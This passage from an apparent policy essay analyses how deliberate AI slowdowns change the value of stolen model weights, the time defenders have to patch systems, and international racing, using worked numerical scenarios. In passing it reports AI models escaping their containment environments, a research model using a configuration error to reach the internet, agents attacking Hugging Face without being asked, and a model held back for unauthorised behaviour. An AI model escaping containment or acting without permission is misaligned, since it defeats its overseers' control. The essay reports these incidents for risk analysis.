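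Toner distinguishes tracking the frontier from controlling a fixed capability. A government can watch the few companies able to train the newest models. But once a model can help a novice attack a power grid, the cost of reproducing that ability keeps falling, so withholding it forever would require more and more surveillance and become less effective. She thinks governments should use the buffer before the capability spreads, and try to lengthen it by delaying the spread or predicting the capability's arrival sooner.

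A slowdown that holds followers back keeps a stolen copy valuable for longer, but it also gives everyone more time to prepare for the followers' models. The slowdown doesn't delay the thief, who already has the capability.

Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable equipment after a dangerous model appears. If open-weight models match that model after eight months, roughly the lag given in *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), the hospital is exposed for ten months to anyone who downloads one. If open-weight models improve at a third of that speed, they take 24 months to catch up, and the hospital finishes six months before they do. A thief who copies the original model on the first day and gets it running after three months can attack the hospital for 15 months in both cases.

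The buffer can also turn out shorter than it looked. Toner warns that someone might develop techniques that suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that leaked systems can keep becoming more capable after the leak. Defenders who prepare only for what a stolen model could do on the day of the theft may therefore be underprepared. The paper also expects society's delay in adapting to become a more serious problem as AI development speeds up, and Toner isn't optimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years.

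Slower progress also has a drawback for defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. How well this works depends partly on the size of the developers' lead. Suppose defenders need a model 10 points better than a stolen copy to find nearly everything the copy could find. They would have one after eight months if the frontier gained 15 points a year, but only after two years if it gained 5.

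Near a performance ceiling, defenders may never get such a lead. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers could still run many more copies of their models than an attacker could. That would help them search more software and give them a substantial advantage over a small criminal group, but less of one over a government with its own data centres.

Slower progress gives defenders weaker models but more time, and whether they lose more than they gain depends on what is holding them up. Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos in April 2026, suggests that many of them are short of time. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. It had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of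 those fixes since September.

VulnCheck sells security services, and its count clearly leaves out some repairs, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a much higher total of at least 129,000 verified flaws. Some reports may not have needed a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. But even if the true number of repairs is many times VulnCheck's count, finding flaws seems to have become much faster than fixing them.

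Repairs take time because someone has to check that each one doesn't break anything else. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted airports worldwide in 2024. They also argue that hospitals, utilities and ports often lack the staff to use a new security tool, even when a developer offers them access. An organisation that already knows of more flaws than it can fix would gain little from a model that finds more, so slower progress would probably help it. Mozilla, which could fix hundreds of flaws in one release, has more to lose from waiting for a better model.

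In some fields, better models may not protect anyone in time. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable program for predicting protein shapes might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Against such threats, defenders lose little from slower AI progress, and they gain time to screen DNA orders and restrict access to laboratory equipment.

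## Deliberate slowdowns and how long weights need protecting

Defenders would gain time if developers slowed down on purpose, but a thief might gain too. A company's decision to pause doesn't bind someone with a copy of its weights, who can go on running the model, train it further or use it for research. An industry-wide shortage of chips or training data, by contrast, usually limits the thief as well.

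### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its models got out of the environments meant to contain them. In August, it stopped training its most powerful models for two weeks, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but continued smaller runs to test its new safeguards. In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

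During the second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic slowed down at an earlier stage, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. The main reasons he gave, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, were the security of the new model's weights and the quality of its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had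 prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented this as restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes one of them, reports that the company had disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month in late October, and had described it as a step against the theft of weights. Anthropic gave the security reason well before the essay, then, though this doesn't establish that it could otherwise have started in November. The pause was only partial. Anthropic had released new versions of two of its Claude models three weeks before the announcement, and then held back further general releases until it could detect misuse better.

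In September, Amodei (2026) argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He wrote that if a slowdown gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could use the time to make the models much safer. He did not want training to stop, and in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

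His title echoes an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which seeks government support for an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or everywhere, build AI above a specified capability level.

Slowing down takes longer than stopping to gain the same amount of time. If developers work at a fraction s of their usual speed for T years, they gain T(1 - s) years, so at half speed they would need two years to gain one. If the frontier had been gaining 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, halving the speed would also keep a copied model within 5 points of the frontier for eight months instead of four.

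Amodei also thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the September essay supports limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards for their weights and to work with the government against the most capable attackers.

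### A copy taken on the first day of a pause

Suppose someone copies the world's best model on the first day of a one-year pause, when the next American company is three months behind and the best Chinese models, which the thief can download, are seven months behind. Anyone who doesn't pause keeps gaining 15 points a year. The three-month gap fits Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The seven-month gap is the average lag that ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes from Epoch AI.

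If only the leading company pauses, its nearest competitor passes the stolen copy after three months and is 5 points ahead of it after seven. Without the pause, the copy would have been 5 points behind after four months, so the pause gives the thief three more months within 5 points of the best model. The company that paused may have more to worry about than its competitors, because its own best model is no better than the copy all year. If the thief takes three months to get the copy running and then improves it at 8 points a year, the copy ends the year 6 points ahead of the original.

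Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was holding back its next pretraining run.

If all the leading American companies pause, the frontier stays where it is until Chinese developers reach it after seven months, and by 11 months those developers are 5 points ahead of the copy. The pause therefore keeps the copy near the frontier almost three times as long, but models that anyone can download still match the copy after seven months.

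Chinese developers might slow down too, because they rely partly on American work. They can distill models, copy methods and, as ChinaTalk points out, wait for training data and tasks to get cheaper. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but IFP thinks distillation halves that lead. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American companies at all.

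A developer that is 13 months behind reaches today's frontier 13 months from now. So if Chinese developers could learn nothing more from American companies, they might still be slightly behind when a one-year pause ended. Thirteen months is probably the longest they could take to reach today's frontier, because they would keep what they had already learned and could go on distilling any American model that stayed on sale.

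ChinaTalk examines limits on companies' compute or on their use of AI in research, but not a complete stop. It expects these limits to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. IFP's numbers help explain why. If 16 times the compute adds 13 months to the lead, and each doubling adds the same amount, then halving compute shortens the lead by just over three months. ChinaTalk also examines longer delays before release, and thinks these would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

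Others think the United States has no time to spare. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that "every month counts" when the lead is only six to nine months. But the size of that lead is weak evidence of how fast Chinese developers would advance with nobody to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts they would push the frontier much further by themselves.

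If every country pauses and inspectors can verify it, a copied model stays level with the frontier for the whole year and within 5 points of it for another four months. The models the thief could download also stop improving, so they take 19 months to match the copy.

| Who pauses for a year | Copy falls 5 points behind the frontier after | Downloadable models match the copy after |
|---|---|---|
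| Nobody | 4 months | 7 months |
| The leading company | 7 months | 7 months |
| All leading American companies | 11 months | 7 months |
| All leading American companies, with Chinese developers unable to learn from them | 16 months | 13 to 14 months |
| All countries | 16 months | 19 months |

A worldwide pause therefore benefits a thief most, provided the thief can evade it. Inspectors would be more likely to notice a new data centre or a very large training run than a stolen model running on a few hundred chips. A government that broke the agreement could then improve its stolen copy while everyone else's development was paused.

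If the agreement limited only the size of training runs, developers could still find better algorithms. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues assume, the leader's effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 14-fold. If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would continue at about 39% of its usual speed, or about 6 points a year. A copy would then fall 5 points behind after ten months. Progress might be slower if developers need ever larger runs to discover better algorithms.

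No such agreement was close in 2026. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September proposal and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline provides no way to verify that anyone has stopped training.

### How a larger lead affects the value of a theft

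Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, attributes the American lead mainly to access to chips. It cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have stayed close by evading export controls and distilling American models. If the United States stopped both, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months; otherwise, China could catch up or overtake it by 2028.

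In a separate statement on open-weight models, Anthropic says that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, because they would restrict Chinese companies it competes with. CEPA, a think tank, is more doubtful about chip controls. It thinks they give American companies a handful of extra years, because China will eventually be able to make its own advanced chips.

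Theft is another way to lose the lead, and it is more rewarding when the lead is larger. Suppose again that a thief takes three months to get a stolen model running. Theft then saves Chinese developers four months if they are seven months behind, and 9 to 21 months if they are 12 to 24 months behind. Policies that stop rivals from buying chips or distilling models therefore make it more important to protect the weights.

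### Models without users

A company that shelves a model still has its weights. GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users after OpenAI halted its rollout, but its weights might have been worth more to a thief than those of any model on sale. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with internal debates who say that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more capable than their released ones. Outsiders can't check this, though ChinaTalk also thinks that unreleased models put the American companies about two months further ahead than the public record suggests. If so, a copy of the best unreleased model would keep its lead over Chinese models for nine months instead of seven. The lead could last longer, because nobody outside the company can distil a model that isn't on sale.

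A thief would also inherit the problems that had kept the model off the market. OpenAI was worried that GPT-6.1 Astra would act without permission, and a thief would probably be worse at monitoring it than OpenAI. That might deter a cautious intelligence service.

Anthropic's delay avoids this problem for as long as it lasts, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. A company that wants time to improve its security therefore gains more by pausing before training a model than by withholding a finished one.

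According to Lotz, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on making future models more capable. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. A thief would have no reason to wait, so a longer wait would shrink the developer's head start. If it took the thief three months to get a stolen model running, a 14-day wait would leave the developer about 11 weeks ahead, while a 90-day wait would leave it with almost no lead. Losing that lead matters most when the model can do much of the research itself.

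Companies also keep models they no longer offer. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models with significant internal use, even if they are never released. Anthropic therefore can't end the risk of theft by deleting an old model.

Most retired models probably need less protection as they age, because a thief gains little from stealing one once a free model can do the same things. Free models normally take months to catch up, but in the example of a worldwide pause they took more than a year and a half. But a retired model should be easier to guard than one in service, because it has no customers and the company can store it on machines with no outside connection.

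### How much more protection a slowdown calls for

A slowdown raises the risk from theft in two ways. A stolen model is worth more because it stays useful for longer, and thieves have more time to steal it while it is still worth having.

The earlier formula for a copy's total value, V = v/(r + d), makes it possible to combine the two. Here v is the yearly benefit at first, r the thief's discount rate, and d the rate at which the benefit shrinks. A model stolen t years after its release is worth only V e^(-dt), because it has already lost some of its usefulness. If the chance of theft in any year is a small number h, the amount that thieves can expect to gain over the model's life is about

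expected gain = hV / d = hv / (d(r + d))

With a discount rate of 0.1 and a 5% yearly chance of theft, this comes to 0.045v if d is 1.0 and 0.167v if d is 0.5. Halving the rate at which a model becomes obsolete therefore multiplies the expected gain by 3.7. To offset this, the developer would have to reduce the yearly chance of theft from 5% to about 1.4%.

The true increase could be larger, because more valuable models may attract more theft attempts. It could be smaller for a company that trains fewer models during a slowdown and so has fewer to guard. For uses that need only a fixed level of ability, such as censorship, the pace of progress hardly changes the value of a stolen copy.

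A slowdown also gives developers time to reduce h. Suppose a company is about to train a much more capable model and needs two years to build protections that lower the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. If it trains the model now, the weights will be at the higher risk for two years, and the total chance of theft over that period will be about 10%. If it waits until the protections are ready, the new weights will never be at the higher risk. A six-week delay would remove only about 6% of the two-year exposure.

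Shorter pauses are more useful for repairs. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up locked-down computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Neither task requires a two-year pause, but constructing new secure buildings or designing special chips might.

Amodei's proposed legislation would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A rule that applied only to deployment would leave a dangerous model's weights exposed from the day its developer finished training it.

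### Whether secure weights encourage a race

Better security could have the unwelcome effect of intensifying AI races between countries. If the loser can soon steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short advantage and losing does little lasting harm. If the weights are secure, the winner keeps its advantage, so both countries have more reason to hurry.

Suppose winning is worth D more to a country than losing, as long as the loser can't get the winner's model. If the loser has an 80% chance of stealing the model soon afterwards, the expected difference is only 0.2D. If better security reduces that chance to 20%, the expected difference is 0.8D, so each side has four times as much at stake.

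Poor security can also make a leader hurry, because it leaves less room to slow down. With secure weights and a seven-month lead, American companies could stop for up to seven months before Chinese ones passed them. If a Chinese company stole the best model on the first day and had it running after three months, the American companies could stop for only three. Secure weights therefore make winning more valuable, but they also let the leader slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leader wants to slow down.

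The strictest security may also matter less if something other than researchers' labour is limiting AI progress. If a laboratory spends half its time waiting for experiments, a stolen model that did all its thinking and programming would only double its research speed, according to the earlier formula. That is still a large advantage, and the thief could also use the model for other things, such as hacking.

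It is also unclear whether a company could achieve the strictest security. RAND's most capable category of attacker is a leading state pursuing one of its highest priorities, with resources comparable to 1,000 exceptional experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. A company might be unable to protect weights it uses every day from such an attacker without restricting its own staff so much that it fell behind competitors. If so, governments should also plan for what happens after a theft. Those plans would matter more if a slowdown kept the stolen model useful for longer.
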